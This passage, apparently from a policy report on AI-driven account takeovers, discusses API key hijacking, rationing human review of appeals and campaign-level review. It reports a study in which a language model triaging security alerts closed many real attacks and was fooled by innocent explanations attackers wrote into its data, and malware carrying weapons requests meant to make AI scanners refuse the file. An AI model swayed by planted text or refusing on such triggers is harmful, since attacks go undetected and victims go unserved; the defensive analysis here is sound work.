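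The provider has little of the evidence that a social network would use. An API key doesn't require two-step login, and the company's own requests come from rented servers that may change often. But the volume, time of day and kind of work all changed together, and the public page showing the key may have a date. If the key appeared there on Friday, the company's story is more credible, though a dishonest customer could publish its own key first.

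The provider can also contain a hijacking more precisely, by cancelling the leaked key, capping spending and leaving the company's other keys working while it investigates. It can also refuse individual requests. Anthropic says it now blocks prohibited cyber activity in real time on its most capable models, which stops the work without having to determine who asked for it. Anthropic also has a programme that lets approved security professionals do riskier work. Those professionals' accounts need the strongest login protection because thieves will value them most.

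### How to ration human review

Mass takeovers can produce more cases than people can read. In an earlier example, 48 reviewers handled 2,000 appeals a day that showed specific signs of a takeover, spending ten minutes on each appeal. If agents increased the number of these appeals to 20,000 a day, the platform would need about 476 reviewers, and the original 48 would get through a tenth of the cases.

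Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, studied a similar shortage for security alerts, rather than appeals, in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Each detection system could show human analysts no more than ten false alarms a day. When the company grew tenfold and that limit stayed the same, the share of attacks detected fell by half.

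Canale then let a language model close alerts that it classified as harmless. The model closed 90% of the false alarms it received, but also 31–44% of the real attacks. It missed even more attacks when attackers wrote innocent explanations into the data it processed. A model that rejects appeals could similarly turn away victims who write badly and accept appeals from scammers who write well.

Fixed rules made the model safer. In Canale's recommended system, the most serious alerts go straight to people, and the model can close any other alert only if it is at least 90% confident. In three simulated runs, the system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In three new runs, the system found 57% of attacks, and the model wrongly closed four. The system found only 17% of attacks of types it hadn't been tuned on. A comparable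 rule for appeals would stop the model from rejecting any case with a specific sign of a takeover.

Attackers also write text meant to stop AI reviewers from working. SiliconANGLE reports that some malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably to make AI scanners refuse to read the file. If an AI reviewer refuses to process an appeal, the case should go to a person rather than count as rejected.

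Platforms can ration their reviewers' time in several ways:

| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Simple | Agents file faster than people |
| Random draw, one entry per account | Filing repeatedly doesn't help | Urgent cases wait as long as minor ones |
| Fee | Makes bulk filing expensive | Excludes owners who have lost their money |
| Identity check | Deters false names | Criminals can buy verified accounts |
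| Strongest evidence and greatest harm first | Likely victims get help sooner | Victims with few traces wait longest |
| One review for a whole campaign | Saves the most time | Guilty owners can hide among victims |

A fee would conflict with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires internal complaints to be free. Identity checks may be a weak filter. Kasada, a company that sells protection against bots, counted 13.2 million sales of accounts advertised with labels such as "verified" in one quarter, for $24.6 million in total, or less than $2 each. The figures come from a vendor and cover many kinds of account, but at prices near that, an identity check won't deter an organised group.

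Reviewing whole campaigns would save much more time. Suppose that 18,000 of the 20,000 appeals come from 30 campaigns, which the platform has identified through shared servers and payment destinations. Reviewers examine 20 accounts from each campaign, for a total of 600, and read the other 2,000 appeals individually. At ten minutes each, these 2,600 reviews would require about 62 people, compared with 476 to review all 20,000 appeals individually.

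If the sampled accounts were all hijacked, the platform can restore the rest of the campaign's accounts, except those with signs that the owner took part. Some guilty owners will still get their accounts back. If 5% of the owners in a campaign were guilty, a sample of 20 accounts would include none of them about 36% of the time. Temporary limits on the restored accounts may be enough protection against scam links, but a person should review each account for violations such as child abuse material.

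Reviewers can take the remaining 2,000 appeals in order of evidence and harm, with perhaps a tenth of their time reserved for cases drawn at random. The random cases give victims who left few traces some chance of a prompt review, and let the platform estimate how many victims it is missing. The platform can also reduce the number of appeals by freezing accounts in a suspected campaign instead of banning them. Owners who prove an account is theirs could then regain access through recovery, without appealing.
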